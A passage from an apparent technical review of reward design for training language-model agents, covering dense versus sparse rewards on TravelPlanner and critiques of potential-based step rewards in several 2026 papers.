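The model rarely solved these problems at first, so it learned almost nothing from the reward for final answers. The similarity reward gives some signal even when every attempt is wrong. The gain also depended on a filter that dropped exercises where all the model's attempts scored about the same. Without the filter, the step-by-step average was 24.7, roughly what it was before training.

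Training on final answers kept the gain and perhaps added to it. How much it added is uncertain, partly because the reported average is 27.6 but the individual scores average only 26.9, so one of the published figures is probably wrong. The tests are also so small that one AIME problem changes the score on its test by 3.3 points. The earlier stage clearly mattered, because the same training on final answers brought the model only to 17.4 when it had first imitated the experts' written solutions word for word.

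Deng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet repairing software, rewarding it only for how similar its commands were to those in the recordings. Given the files that needed changing, it fixed 14.8 per cent of the problems in a standard test, compared with 5.8 per cent before training. Another project's model, trained by imitation from the same starting point, fixed 8.4 per cent, but differences in the training data may explain part of that gap.

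### Dense and sparse rewards for a travel planner

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared rewards on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. A model uses six search tools to put together an itinerary, which succeeds only if it passes every check of common sense and every requirement of the customer, such as a budget. They used four rewards:

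- Dense: the share of checks passed in each of the two groups, plus extra for passing a whole group and for success.
- Semi-sparse: only the extras for a whole group and for success.
- Sparse: success only.
- Dense-to-sparse: the dense reward at first, changing to the sparse one during training.

The program calculates all of these rewards once, from the finished itinerary, so the model can't earn more by repeating a step. A successful itinerary also earns the maximum reward under every version.

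All models were first trained on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model and then with GRPO. The table gives, in percent, the success rate on new trips and, after the slash, the average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions answered using a Wikipedia search tool.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
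| Dense | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | **62.8** / 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 / **25.6** | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / **42.9** |
| Sparse | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Dense-to-sparse | **34.9** / 16.9 | **49.9** / **35.0** | 57.0 / 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need the gradual change from dense to sparse rewards, while the largest can use the dense reward throughout. The evidence is modest. With 1,000 test trips, each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the dense-to-sparse reward beat the sparse one by only 1.1 points in the smallest model. The clearest difference is in the largest model, where the dense reward beat the dense-to-sparse one by 5.8 points.

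On the factual questions, the dense reward lowered the largest model's accuracy from 41.9 to 36.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the reward is so specific to travel plans. But the sparse reward also lowered accuracy, to 38.7 per cent, so density can't be the only cause. In the smallest model, the dense-to-sparse reward gave the best travel plans but the worst answers to the factual questions, which a designer who tested only travel planning would have missed.

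### Potential-based rewards for steps

Training can also reward partial success step by step. *Tev* (2026) gives each task a progress measure Φ that equals 1 exactly when the agent's work passes the final check, and rewards each step with the change in Φ. Over an attempt, these rewards sum to the final progress minus the starting progress. This reward deliberately gives up policy invariance so that a near miss earns more than a complete failure, but any attempt that passes still earns more than any that fails.

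That ordering applies to single attempts, not to averages. Suppose one approach passes half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another never passes but always gets 80 per cent of the way. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.8, so training favours the approach that never passes. The dense reward for travel plans could have the same effect.

Potential-based shaping would avoid this, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states its usual conditions for language-model agents, including zero potential at the end. But a correct shaping term has no effect when GRPO compares only the total rewards of whole answers. The term adds the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to the total reward of every answer to a prompt, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average. The term can help only if the training program gives each step its own credit.

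This may be one reason some methods leave out the condition on the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for reasoning quality as the potential and presents a theorem that the optimal policy stays the same. But the differences in potential add up to the score of the finished response, which depends on what the model wrote. The total is an ordinary bonus for a high score, so telescoping doesn't prove the theorem.

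A non-zero potential at the end is harmless if it equals the true task reward. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a search agent that gathers evidence for a second model, which writes the answer. After each search, the second model answers from the evidence so far, and the search agent earns the change in the answer's reward. If the second model stays the same, these changes add up to the reward for the final answer minus a constant, so the best search policy doesn't change.

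*TACO* (2026) similarly rewards tool use by taking the correctness of the model's answer after a tool call and subtracting its correctness before the call. On its own, this difference would favour a model that starts with a wrong answer and then corrects it over one that was right from the start. Full potential-based shaping prevents this by also penalising the earlier drop in correctness. The paper describes its link to the theorem as a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the whole method.

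A learned potential can also change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) takes its potential from a model that predicts the length of the text. It recommends keeping that model fixed, although Devlin and Kudenko's result allows changes between responses.

A program can check each step of a mathematical proof exactly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises with every correct step and collapses at the first error. The paper offers this as a model of good step rewards, but without a guarantee, because the true value of a partial proof is unknown and a valid step may not help complete the proof.

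*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates potentials from the model's own attempts. A situation's potential is the average return of all attempts at the task that passed through it. The method rates each action by the change in potential, compares that rating with those of other actions from the same situation, and adds the result to the advantage, with more weight on tasks where the model usually fails. This separates good actions from bad ones within failed attempts, where all actions would otherwise look equally bad.

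Zheng and colleagues point out that their method doesn't have the guarantee of potential-based shaping. But if the estimates are accurate, the change in potential is close to the action's true advantage, so the extra term pushes in the same direction as ordinary training. The estimates can be wrong because the program treats any two situations with the same latest observation as identical. In one household task, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. When it arrives at the closed cabinet, it gets the same message whether the mug is hot or cold, so opening the cabinet gets the same potential in both cases.
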